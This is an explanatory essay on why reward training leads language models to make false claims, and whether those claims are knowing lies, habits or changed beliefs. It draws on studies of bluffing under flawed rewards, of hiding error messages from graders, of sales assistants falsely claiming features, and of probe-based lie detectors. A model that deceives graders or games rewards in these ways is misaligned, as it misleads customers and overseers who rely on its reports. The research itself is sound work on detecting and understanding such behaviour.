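# Whether false claims learned from reward are lies, habits or mistaken beliefs

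## How reward produces false claims, and three ways to explain them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. They then train it with a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. This second stage makes the model useful as an assistant, but it can also teach the model to make false statements, because a grader will sometimes score a false answer above a true one. A reward-shaped false claim is a false statement that a model makes more often because training rewarded it.

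Why a model makes such a claim is an open question. The model may represent the truth and contradict it. It may have learned a way of answering that doesn't depend on what is true. Or the reward may have changed what the model believes. The difference matters in practice because many proposed lie detectors look for a conflict between what a model believes and what it says, and a model that believes its false claim has no such conflict.

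In an invented example, an online shop uses a language model as its sales assistant and gives it each phone's data sheet along with the customer's question. A customer asks whether a certain phone supports 5G. The data sheet lists 4G as the fastest network, but the model answers, "Yes, this phone supports 5G." Before reward training, the model usually answered this question correctly.

### How reward changes the answers

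The score can come from people, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices and train the assistant to score well on it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes this as the standard method. The fit uses the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If A scores one point higher, people should choose it about 73% of the time. The reward model therefore learns what people pick, which matches the truth only as far as people can tell what is true.

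The score can also come from a program, for example one that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons about this stage of training, recommends such verifiable rewards wherever a task allows them, because a reward model is an approximation and the assistant under training can find its flaws. Many tasks do not allow them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that automatic checks usually capture a narrow notion of quality, so developers still need human judgement for subjective tasks, such as judging a sales conversation.

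Whatever its source, the score enters training at the same place. In the simplest method, which *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) sets out, the algorithm samples an answer y to a prompt x and moves the parameters θ in the direction

r(x, y) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x).

Here πθ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, the gradient ∇θ log πθ(y | x) is the direction in which changing the parameters θ makes y more likely, and the reward r sets how far the parameters move in that direction. Whether y is true can affect the update only through r, for instance when r is based on comparing y with an expert's reference answer.

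A widely used variant, GRPO, scores answers against one another. It draws a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Suppose the shop's assistant produces eight answers to the 5G question, six of them true and two false, and the grader likes a cheerful sale and gives 1 to each false answer and 0 to each true one. The average is 0.25. Each false answer then gets a push of +0.75 and each true one a push of −0.25, and the next group will probably contain more false answers. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give the expected size of this push toward the honest answer as

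(n − 1) · h(1 − h) · (μ_honest − μ_false),

where n is the size of the group, h is the current probability of the honest answer, and each μ is the average pay for that answer. In the shop, with h at 0.75, the push is 7 × 0.1875 × (−1), or about −1.3. By the time h has fallen to 0.05 it is only about −0.3. The pressure fades because hardly any honest answers remain in the group for the algorithm to compare with the false ones.

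### Why graders pay for claims they cannot check

If the shop's grader had the data sheet open, the false answer would lose, but a grader who reads only the conversation may prefer it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this situation mathematically for RLHF in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the assistant observes everything that happens, while the person who compares its work sees only part of it, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever looks better under that belief. They prove that standard RLHF then favours the behaviour that looks best to the person, which can differ from the best behaviour.

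Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. A person who reads a log without errors cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried it, failed and hid the failure. If the person thinks hiding is unlikely, the clean log earns a good score and training favours hiding. The general theorem compares an assistant that only appears optimal with one that is optimal but doesn't appear so. The first assistant must show at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, where the person overrates its work more than they would overrate the other assistant's, and its work looks better as a result. Claiming 5G to please a grader is an example. The other is overjustification, where the assistant gives up real value so that the person will not underrate it, like a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's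 work.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on tiny simulated decision problems with an artificial grader and no language model. The simulated assistant switched from honest logging to hiding errors exactly where the theory predicted. The definition of "deceptive inflation" depends on the grader's mistake, not on what the assistant believes. The theorem therefore explains why false claims earn reward, but it is compatible with any account of what goes on inside the model that makes them.

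Automatic checks can leave the same gap. Bottman and Oblomkov consider a model that must judge whether a Python function is correct. The model can answer BUGGY and supply an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. It can also answer CORRECT, which no finite set of tests can confirm. Training that bases reward on tests therefore rewards CORRECT on every faulty function whose fault the tests miss. To study this, they built a reward that gives b for CORRECT without running any tests, and r for BUGGY when the supplied input makes the function fail. On a faulty function, the false answer always receives b, while the honest answer receives p·r on average, where p is the model's rate of success at finding a failing input. For one of their code models, p was 0.735 before training. With b and r equal, the honest answer therefore averaged 0.735 times the reward for the false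 one, and r would have to exceed about 1.36 times b for the honest answer to receive more.

Comparing p·r with b predicted collapse fairly well across seven conditions, all with small models. Bottman and Oblomkov count a run as collapsed if the model ends up giving an honest verdict on at most a fifth of the cases where bluffing was possible. No run with p·r above b collapsed, and runs with p·r below b collapsed unless training raised the model's success rate quickly enough. In one condition with p·r slightly below b, honesty fell at first in four runs where a checker confirmed the honest answers, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Four other runs started with the same average reward but rewarded honest answers at random, and all of them collapsed because getting better at proving the honest answer earned nothing extra.

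They also found that rewarding a true claim can encourage a false one. CORRECT is the right verdict on correct functions, but each reward for it there also pushes the model toward the same verdict on faulty ones. Runs slightly above the line therefore moved toward bluffing before they recovered, and on code their honesty fell nearly to zero. In the single run trained only on faulty functions, honesty rose from the start. The same applies to the shop if most of its phones support 5G, because every deserved reward for "yes" on those phones raises the chance of "yes" on the one that lacks it.

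### Three explanations of one sentence

The assistant now tells customers that the 4G phone supports 5G, and three explanations fit. In a *knowing lie*, the model represents the truth and treats it as true, but makes the false claim anyway. The assistant has taken in the entry on the data sheet and contradicts it. In a *habitual misreport*, the false claim comes from a learned pattern of answering that does not depend on whether the claim is true. The assistant answers "yes" to questions about features, whatever the sheet lists. In a *distorted belief*, training has changed what the model takes to be true, and the false claim matches that belief.

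*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) illustrates the same division with a model that developers fine-tune (train further on example answers) to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or learned to produce it as a reflex, with no internal sense of asserting a falsehood. The answer is the same in all three cases, so an observer who reads only the answers can't tell which case applies.

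The worry goes back to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), which borrows a comparison from the study of animals. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play has misled its owner, but it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that hints at conditioning. They see the same ambiguity in models that give a wrong answer whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. Such a model may "know" the answer is false, or training may have led it to believe that the trigger changes which answer is right.

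A tester cannot distinguish the explanations using the original sentence alone, so the table shows what each one predicts in three situations. In the third, the assistant also packs the orders and must put either a 4G or a 5G SIM card in the box, with no customer to please.

| Explanation | A neutral question, with no sale at stake | A reading of the activations (the model's internal signals) | A choice of SIM card |
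|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing lie | "No, only 4G" | The truth is readable, and the model treats it as true | 4G |
| Habitual misreport | "Yes" if the question resembles those in training, otherwise probably "no" | The truth may be readable, but the false answer does not depend on it | 4G, if packing falls outside the habit |
| Distorted belief | "Yes" | The false claim reads as true | 5G |

The rows for lying and for habit overlap a good deal. Under both, the model may answer a neutral question correctly and choose the correct card, and the truth may be readable from its activations. The data sheet is part of the input, so some trace of "4G" may survive inside a model that doesn't use it in its answer. Lying and habit differ in whether the truth plays any part when the model produces the false sentence, and none of the three columns shows that directly.

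*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses the neutral question as one of three working criteria for belief. A model counts as believing the truth if it gives the true answer once the tester removes the pressure to say otherwise and changes as little else as possible. Another criterion is that the model's input contains clear evidence for the fact. By that standard, the shop's assistant believes that the phone lacks 5G as soon as it receives the data sheet, so its answer is a knowing falsehood by definition. This is a sensible way to label a large dataset, but it assumes that the two rival explanations are false.

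Actions can also mislead. In summer 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues distinguished a model's *stated belief*, its reply to a direct question, from its *revealed belief*, which a tester infers from a choice that depends on the fact. They deliberately made a judge model wrong about fruit, then trained question-answering models on its verdicts, some by reinforcement learning and some by fine-tuning on the answers it accepted. One, a version of GPT-3.5, stated that bananas are green. When asked what to paint with a girl whose favourite colour is yellow, it chose an apple over a banana, in line with its false claim. When asked for something to add "yellow life" to a still-life painting, it chose the banana. A tester who had tried only one scenario would have reached a confident conclusion that the other contradicted. This is an anecdote from one model, but it is a reason to distrust any single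 cell of the table.

### What lie detectors read, and how researchers score them

Some detectors use the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The simplest kind, the linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and one word-piece and turns it into a probability. A *truth probe* learns from labelled true and false statements to predict whether a statement is true. In the shop example, it would score the sentence about 5G. Other probes look for lying itself. Cooney and colleagues trained one on activations from the point where a model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it lied in its last message.

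Other detectors need only the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers. After the claim about 5G, a tester can ask "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probability of "no" with that of "yes", even if the model replies "yes". Hollinsworth and colleagues use this score as a baseline for their probes. Cooney and colleagues also tested a less direct version, which asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspect statement and trains a classifier on the probabilities of its answers.

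The remaining approach is to read what the model writes. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model, the judge, can search that reasoning for an admission such as "the sheet lists 4G, but the customer wants 5G". In Cooney and colleagues' version, the judge rates its confidence that the model is lying from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a detection. The method depends on the model writing down its actual reasons.

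Researchers usually report results for all of these with two measures. One is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest statement, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives two lies the scores 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest statements 0.7 and 0.2. Pairing each lie with each honest statement gives four pairs, and the lie scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

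*Balanced accuracy* measures how well a detector gives yes-or-no verdicts, which require a threshold. It is the average of the detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest statements, and guessing again scores 0.5. A detector that flags 60 of 100 lies and clears 810 of 900 honest statements is right on 60% of the lies and 90% of the honest statements, so its balanced accuracy is 0.75. A detector that never flags anything would be right on 900 of the 1,000 statements, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

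A detector's balanced accuracy can fall to chance while its AUROC stays above chance. With a threshold of 0.95, the detector with the four scores above would flag nothing, so its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, but its AUROC would still be 0.75. Cooney and colleagues found a similar result with an activation probe whose threshold they had set so that it flagged 1% of a set of ordinary answers. On models that a prompt had told to lie, the probe's AUROC was 0.91 and its balanced accuracy was 0.85. On models that they had fine-tuned on example transcripts to hide something, with no reward involved, these fell to 0.75 and 0.52. The probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but at that threshold its classifications were close to guessing.

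## The case that the model knows the truth and contradicts it

The idea that a model can know something its output does not show is older than most of the assistants now in use. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planner that chooses whichever actions lead to good-looking predictions. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is actually happening. They argued that in such cases the model "knows" about the tampering, although nobody could tell from the predicted picture.

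Later work often builds on this picture. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) starts from the assumption that an AI is knowledgeable but its behaviour is untrustworthy, and searches its activations for patterns that point to the truth. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, define lying as generating statements that the model believes to be false. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe honesty as accurately reporting one's beliefs. By these definitions, the shop's assistant lies about 5G only if it still believes, after reward training, that the phone stops at 4G. Calling the claim a lie therefore requires a reason to think that reward changes what the model says but not what it believes.

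### Why reward might change only the last step

The reward depends only on the words of the answer. Suppose one copy of the assistant has come to believe that the phone supports 5G, while another still believes the data sheet, which lists 4G, but says "yes" anyway. Both give the same answer and get the same reward, so the reward on this answer does not favour the changed belief. But the same assistant must also pack the right SIM card and perhaps tell an engineer which networks the phone can use. If those tasks are rewarded for accuracy, the wrong belief loses some of that reward. On this argument, the change that loses the least reward is to the last step, where the model turns what it has worked out into words, and the knowledge that other tasks need survives.

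A language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the features φ. The last step is a linear layer that Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, calls the classifier. It turns the features into probabilities for the next word, softmax(Wφ), where W holds the classifier's weights.

Suppose a toy assistant is asked whether various phones support 5G. Its features include a truth signal t, which is +1 if the phone supports 5G and −1 if it doesn't. Its log-odds of answering "yes" over "no" are 2t + w, where w starts at 0, so it says "yes" for 88% of questions about 5G phones and 12% of questions about 4G phones. If reward training raises w to 3 and changes nothing else, these figures become 99% and 73%. The assistant now misleads most people who ask about a 4G phone, but t is still −1 for that phone, and anyone who could read t would find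 the truth.

Tomihari found some evidence that the classifier changes early in reward training. Tomihari measured how far each group of parameters had moved from its starting values, as a share of its final distance from them. The classifier covered its distance faster than the 32 layers before it. But a part can change early without causing most of the new behaviour.

Tomihari's mathematical analysis also predicts a change like the one in w. When the feature vectors for different texts point in broadly similar directions, part of each rewarded update raises the probability of the rewarded word in every context. The average cosine similarity between feature vectors was 0.61 and 0.66 in the two models measured, where 1 means the same direction. This supports the argument that knowledge survives, since a general push toward "yes" need not change t. It supports the habit explanation equally,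 because that push is the same whether or not "yes" is true.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for what changed inside a one-billion-parameter model as it learned grade-school mathematics from rewards for correct answers. They examined 13 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The AUROC of probes for reasoning mistakes stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 throughout. A probe that had to tell early checkpoints from late ones reached 0.93 at the final answer token but was near chance on the reasoning steps. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but before that rise the model could already solve 94.5% of the problems at least once in 256 tries. This fits a wider finding, summarised in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves a model's first answer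 but rarely lets it solve problems that the starting model could not solve in many attempts.

Rewards for correct answers give a model no reason to hide anything, so these results are indirect evidence. Slightly more direct evidence comes from a public series of checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model whose answers got worse during training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed the model through 2,400 steps of GRPO on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while a refitted probe for that information showed no trend. The paper cautions that failing to detect a trend does not prove the information stayed constant. The training also did not reward the errors, which look like a side effect.

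Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that stored facts survive post-training, which turns a model into an assistant. They gave models from before and after post-training a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one with Seattle in place of Paris. They then copied activations from the true run into the false run, one location at a time, and recorded which copies pushed the answer from FALSE toward TRUE. These locations show where the model stores the relevant knowledge. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of locations before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher on every dataset. The direction in the activations that separates true from false statements also stayed similar.

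Du and colleagues also found one difference. Activations copied from the original model almost always worked in the assistant, but copies in the other direction often failed, so post-training had added new representations alongside the old ones. The developers of these assistants wanted accurate answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same map would survive a reward for false ones. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) similarly found that models fine-tuned in synthetic settings typically learned a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remained underneath, and that a few further training steps could bring those capabilities back.

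The claim that only the last step changes, taken literally, fits other models badly. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by GRPO on a game, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026) found the largest reorganisation around layer 12, in the middle of the network, while the late layers changed comparatively little. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning* (2026) found that the gains from reward training in vision-language models were in the middle-to-late layers. Keeping the late layers fixed during reward training removed the improvement, while keeping only the early layers fixed gave better results than ordinary reward training.

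A result about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, is even harder to reconcile with the idea that a model overrules a correct answer at the last moment. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a prompt states a user's wrong opinion, and the model's preference moves toward that opinion around layers 16 to 19. The model never strongly prefers the correct answer along the way. Its internal representations diverge most sharply a few layers later. The experiment varied the prompt and did not isolate the effect of reward, but it does show that a wrong answer can take hold well before the final layer. The defensible part of the argument is the more modest claim that training can change what a model says without erasing the fact it contradicts.

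### A reward that pays for an unproved claim

Bottman and Oblomkov tested that claim on models whose false statements came from the reward itself. Their main task uses Datalog, a small logic language. Each problem gives some facts, some rules for deriving more facts, and a goal, and the model must decide whether the goal follows. Suppose A and B are facts, A and B together give C, C gives D, and F gives E. The goal D follows, and its proof runs from A and B through C. If the rule for D requires F instead of C, D no longer follows, because nothing gives F. The model can show this by listing everything that does follow (A, B and C) with the reason for each, a list Bottman and Oblomkov call a closure.

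The problems come in pairs that differ by one rule, which makes the goal derivable in one problem and underivable in the other. Both problems have the same facts, number of rules and length, so none of these features indicates the answer. The model answers DERIVABLE with a proof or UNDERIVABLE with a closure, and a program checks the proof or closure.

| Answer | Reward if the goal follows | Reward if it does not |
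|---|---|---|
| DERIVABLE, with a valid proof | 1 | Cannot occur |
| DERIVABLE, without a valid proof | b | b (the bluff) |
| UNDERIVABLE, with a valid closure | Cannot occur | r |
| UNDERIVABLE, without a valid closure | 0 | 0 |

The reward b for an unproved DERIVABLE is a deliberate flaw, corresponding to the reward for CORRECT in the code task. The checker receives only the answer and its certificate, so it cannot distinguish a bluff from a failed proof of a goal that does follow, and it has to reward both equally. This reward strongly affects honesty, meaning the share of underivable problems on which the model answers UNDERIVABLE. When Bottman and Oblomkov set b to 0 and r to 1, so that only valid certificates earned a reward, honesty stayed between 90% and 99.5% throughout training.

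These runs used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Bottman and Oblomkov first fine-tuned it on 11,700 problems with correct proofs and closures. Before reward training began, it was about 99% honest on problems whose proofs are two levels deep. It also wrote valid closures for 77% of its UNDERIVABLE answers on fresh problems, so its success rate p was 0.77.

The derivation of the threshold needs only one GRPO group. Take a goal that does not follow and n answers to it, of which k bluff. Each bluff earns b. Each honest attempt earns r with probability p and nothing otherwise, so it earns p·r on average. The group's expected average is therefore (k·b + (n − k)·p·r)/n. GRPO pushes each answer up or down according to its distance from that average, which gives

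bluff: ((n − k)/n) · (b − p·r)

honest attempt: (k/n) · (p·r − b).

Both signs depend only on whether p·r exceeds b. If the group contains both kinds of answer, their mix changes the strength of the push but not its direction. Honesty should therefore survive when p·r/b is above 1 and collapse when it is below 1.

Suppose a certified UNDERIVABLE earns 1.2 times the bluff's reward. Nearly a quarter of attempts at this honest answer fail, so an average attempt earns 0.77 × 1.2 = 0.92 times the bluff's reward. In a group with two bluffs and six attempts, each bluff gets an expected push of about +0.06, in units of b, and each attempt gets about −0.02. If the certified answer earns 1.4 times the bluff's reward, an average attempt earns 1.08 times that reward and the signs reverse. The break-even ratio is 1/0.77, or about 1.30.

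The results roughly matched this prediction. With r/b at about 1.03, every run reached 0% honesty within 100 steps. At about 1.2, a run that rewarded honest answers at random, with probability 0.77, also ended at 0%. Two runs at the same ratio under the real checker ended at 76% and 35%, because p rises during training under the checker and honesty can then recover. At nearly 1.4, the two runs under the checker ended at 94% and 96%, and the run with random rewards ended at 87%.

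### The pull from problems where the verdict is right

The comparison of p·r with b ignores the derivable problems, where each deserved reward for DERIVABLE also encourages the bluff, just as rewards for CORRECT on sound functions did. Bottman and Oblomkov add this pull as a term κ. To a first approximation, a training step raises honesty exactly when

p̃·r/b > 1 + κ, with κ = s · (W_o · c)/(W_t · b).

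The rate p̃ is the success rate p, weighted toward the problems on which the model still gives both verdicts. W_t and W_o measure how unsettled the model's verdicts are on the underivable and derivable problems, respectively. Each is a sum of h(1 − h) over those problems, where h is the probability of answering UNDERIVABLE, so a problem contributes 0.25 if the model gives each verdict half the time and nothing if it always gives the same one. The quantity c is how much more reward the right verdict gets than the wrong one on derivable problems, and s measures how far an update on a derivable problem moves the verdict on an underivable one, relative to an update on another underivable problem.

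For the model above, s was 1.03, W_o/W_t was 1.57 and c was about 1. With b at 0.6, κ is 1.03 × 1.57 / 0.6, or about 2.7. Honesty would rise from the first step only if p̃·r/b were above 3.7, which is higher than any ratio in the experiment. The pull fades because the model soon answers DERIVABLE on almost every derivable problem, so those groups no longer contain two verdicts for GRPO to compare, and W_o shrinks toward zero. In runs with p·r/b at 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to 84–94% at the first evaluations, then recovered to 94–98%.

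The value of s is relevant to the dispute over whether the model knows the truth. A value near 1 means that, before reward training, an update moves the verdict on every problem by almost the same amount, "as if it shifted one bias shared by both classes". That bias corresponds to w in the toy assistant, and a model could acquire it and still be able to tell the two kinds of problem apart.

Reward also pushed the code models in the other direction, toward calling correct programs buggy. When p·r/b was 3, rewards for BUGGY also changed the answers on correct programs, and after 100 steps the two models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74%. In the run trained only on faulty programs, the model called every program buggy after 30 steps, including the correct ones. Its 100% honesty score is little evidence that it consulted the truth, because the measure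 counts only faulty programs.

### What a frozen probe finds in the collapsed models

To see what a collapsed model still represents, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe on the Datalog model before reward training. The probe learned to separate derivable from underivable problems using the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its verdict. They chose layer 27, where the probe worked best on the starting model and classified 99% of held-out problems correctly. They then froze the probe and applied it to ten models that had collapsed during training on the two-level problems, each of which answered UNDERIVABLE on at most 1% of the underivable problems. Four of these models had trained under the checker and six with random rewards for the honest verdict.

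Freezing the probe makes the test harder to pass. A new probe fitted to a trained model can detect the information in whatever form it now takes, and such probes correctly classified 97.5% to 98.8% of held-out problems in the ten models. A frozen probe works only if the old direction in the activations still separates derivable problems from underivable ones. It did so with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99, so a derivable problem almost always scored above an underivable one, even though the model now called both derivable.

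The frozen probe classifies a problem as derivable if its score is above 0. The average score on underivable problems was between −18 and −9 in runs that stayed honest. In the collapsed models it was between +2 and +13, which is above the cutoff but still below the average for derivable problems, between +22 and +27. The probe therefore classified 55% to 98% of the underivable problems in these models as derivable at its original cutoff, in line with the model's own answers. In the run with p·r/b at 0.40, its accuracy over both kinds of problem was 51%, although its AUROC was still 0.92.

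These scores also count against the literal version of the last-step argument. If training had altered only the final classifier, the activations at layer 27 would be unchanged, and the frozen probe would have given the same scores. The scores on underivable problems rose, so training must have changed the network at or before layer 27.

Bottman and Oblomkov still call the collapse bluffing. They first use the word for a choice under the reward, a verdict that earns b whether or not it is true. They justify the stronger sense with the probe result, arguing that the model stops reporting the difference between the two kinds of problem but continues to represent it. Some runs also recovered. One, with p·r/b at 0.95, fell to 6% honesty at step 80 and was back at 81% by step 120. In the runs that ended honest, including those that had fallen and recovered, the frozen probe classified 91% to 99.6%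 of problems correctly at its original cutoff. Someone who thinks the model knowingly lies can compare this recovery with the capabilities that Jain and colleagues revived in a few steps. The comparison is loose, because the recovering models had never stopped producing some honest answers for the checker to reward.

The false claims could be habits. The collapsed models output DERIVABLE for nearly every problem, and always giving that answer requires no information about the problem. The surviving distinction shows that the model still computes whether the goal follows, or something close to it, but the verdict may ignore the result. Training still rewards this computation, because on derivable problems a valid proof gets a reward of 1 and an unproved claim gets 0.6. The model could therefore use the information to write the proof while a fixed bias produces the verdict. The measured value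 of s fits this reading well, since it describes an update that pushes both kinds of problem toward one answer.

The probe's cutoff may be evidence that the reward changed the model's belief. Before training, a positive score meant that the goal was derivable. After training, most underivable problems score positive in most of the collapsed models. If the original scale measured what the model takes to be true, the model now believes that most of these goals are derivable, though less firmly than it believes this of goals that are. Someone who thinks the model is knowingly lying could reply that the starting model was right about 99% of the time, so the probe may have learned to detect the answer the model was about to give as well as the truth. A shift in the score could then reflect a change in the model's belief or only in its answer.

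The AUROC rules out one kind of distorted belief, in which training erases the difference between true and false cases. It doesn't show whether the model now divides them at a different point, and it can't distinguish a lie from a habit, because the difference would survive in either case. If a collapsed model answered a neutral question correctly, that would weaken the case for a changed belief, but Bottman and Oblomkov report no such test.

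The study also used a narrow range of models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and trained them for only 30 to 200 steps of GRPO. All the probe results come from one 3-billion-parameter model on Datalog, so the study doesn't show whether the code models that called faulty programs correct still represented the faults. On problems with proofs three levels deep, the probe was only 90% accurate to begin with, and its AUROC in the six collapsed runs was between 0.895 and 0.953.

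The probe was linear and used one token position. That position suits these models because they state their verdict first, but it can't be used to study what happens while a model writes out reasoning before it answers. The model also worked out the truth from the prompt each time. The frozen probe did not test whether a fact learned in earlier training would survive a reward for denying it.

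## The case that the model has learned a habit of reporting

The constant answer of the collapsed Datalog models could be a habit. This explanation has two versions, which predict different things about the model's internals. Under *indifference*, the model represents the truth, but its answer does not depend on it. Under *reflex*, the model never works out the truth about the question.

In the shop example, an indifferent assistant checks the customer's question against the data sheet, and its activations represent the result, "no 5G". It still says "yes" because it has learned to confirm whatever feature the customer asks about. A reflexive assistant has the same tendency but never checks the question against the sheet. A good truth probe should therefore find the correct answer in the indifferent assistant's activations but not in the reflexive assistant's.

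Dependence on the truth also comes in degrees. The toy assistant from the previous section, with its log-odds of 2t + w for "yes", still depended on the truth signal t after w had risen to 3. Under pure indifference, t would still exist, unlike under reflex, but its weight would be 0, so the assistant would say "yes" for 95% of phones of either kind.

Reward training could plausibly produce either version. A model that reads the data sheet's entry and contradicts it earns no more than one that ignores it. The link from the entry to the answer lowers reward because it sometimes produces an honest "no", so training would tend to weaken it. Training would not put similar pressure on t, which the model still needs for other tasks. Indifference therefore seems more likely when the model could already work out the truth before training. Reflex is more plausible when it could not, because the question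 was too hard or the input did not contain the answer.

### Frankfurt's advertiser

Frankfurt described this kind of speech in people in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, which separates the bullshitter from the liar. A liar misrepresents the facts, or what he believes them to be. A bullshitter may do neither, and what he says may even be true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." The bullshitter appears to be informing people while he is after something else. When the essay became a book, The Daily Princetonian (2005) reported an example from Frankfurt that fits the shop well, an advertiser who cares more about selling a product than about the truth about it.

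*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) applies the idea of bullshit to language models and distinguishes two kinds. Hard bullshit requires an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing. Soft bullshit requires only that the speaker has no regard for the truth, so it includes claims made out of indifference or reflex. A habit need not be hard bullshit, because it can exist without a hidden purpose.

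Hicks and colleagues argue that a model's factual errors are neither lies nor hallucinations, because both require some concern with truth, and language models "are simply not designed to accurately represent the way the world is". This argument applies to true answers as well as false ones, and to models before reward training as well as after it, so it can't explain why rewarding a model makes its false claims more common.

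In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) ties the idea more directly to reward, arguing that human raters prefer confident, complete answers to honest admissions of uncertainty. This creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". He calls the result structural indifference and distinguishes it from deception. His description of the reward fits a grader who cannot check the facts, but the claim that such a reward makes the model indifferent to truth needs evidence. A model may already tend to give true answers before reward training, and a reward that ignores truth can leave some of that tendency in place. An experiment can measure how much remains.

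### What customer feedback did to a shopping assistant

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants for a simulated marketplace. Each conversation concerns three products of one type, such as televisions or laptops. The assistant sees eight features of each product, while the customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about the rest. The customers were simulated too. At the end of the conversation, Llama-3.1-70B, a larger open model, compared two versions of the assistant's service and chose the better one, before learning whether the product met the customer's requirement. The team collected 10,000 such comparisons and used them to train assistants with both PPO, a relative of GRPO that here relies on a reward model, and DPO, which adjusts the assistant directly from the comparisons.

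During training, customers' ratings rose while their purchases got worse. The average for an assistant based on Llama-2-7b ended below zero on a scale where buying a product without the required feature counts as −1 and buying nothing counts as 0. In one conversation, the trained assistant told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The team also trained assistants on feedback that the simulated customer gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. In the same conversation, that version truthfully answered that none of the televisions had 8K. The comparison links the false claims to feedback given before customers could find out that the claims were false.

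In a second paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tested two of these assistants, based on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after the training. They used 1,200 shopping scenarios, each with a required feature such as 5G support, and looked only at the cheapest of the three products, since a cheap product with the right feature pleases the customer most. They wrote three versions of each scenario, in which the assistant's table listed the required feature as present, absent or not specified. A separate language model classified each reply's claim about the feature as positive, negative or uncertain. The table below gives the share of replies that claimed the feature was present.

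| Entry in the assistant's table | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The middle row is hard to explain as lying. When the table does not specify the feature, the assistant has no fact about the product to contradict, yet both models claimed the feature about four times in five. The assistant could still be lying about what it knows, since "not specified" is itself a fact in its input. But then the lying explanation needs one kind of lie for absent features and another for unspecified ones, while a tendency to confirm whatever the customer wants explains both.

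Liang and colleagues measured how closely claims followed the table with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two classifications are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. For Llama-3-8b, Cramér's V fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after training. For Llama-2-7b, it fell from about 0.43 to 0.21, calculated from the published percentages. Liang and colleagues conclude that the trained model's behaviour becomes largely indifferent to the truth it has observed.

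"Largely" needs care, because an assistant that ignored the table would make positive claims at the same rate in all three rows, and after training Llama-3-8b still claimed a present feature far more often than an absent one. Under the toy formula, the log-odds of a positive claim are a·t + w, where t is +1 for present features and −1 for absent ones. For Llama-3-8b, a fell from about 2.0 to 1.5 and w rose from about 0 to 2.3. For Llama-2-7b, a fell from about 1.3 to 1.0 and w rose from −0.1 to 1.9. In both models the influence of the table, a, fell by only about a quarter, and most of the new false claims came from the rise in w, a general push toward "yes".

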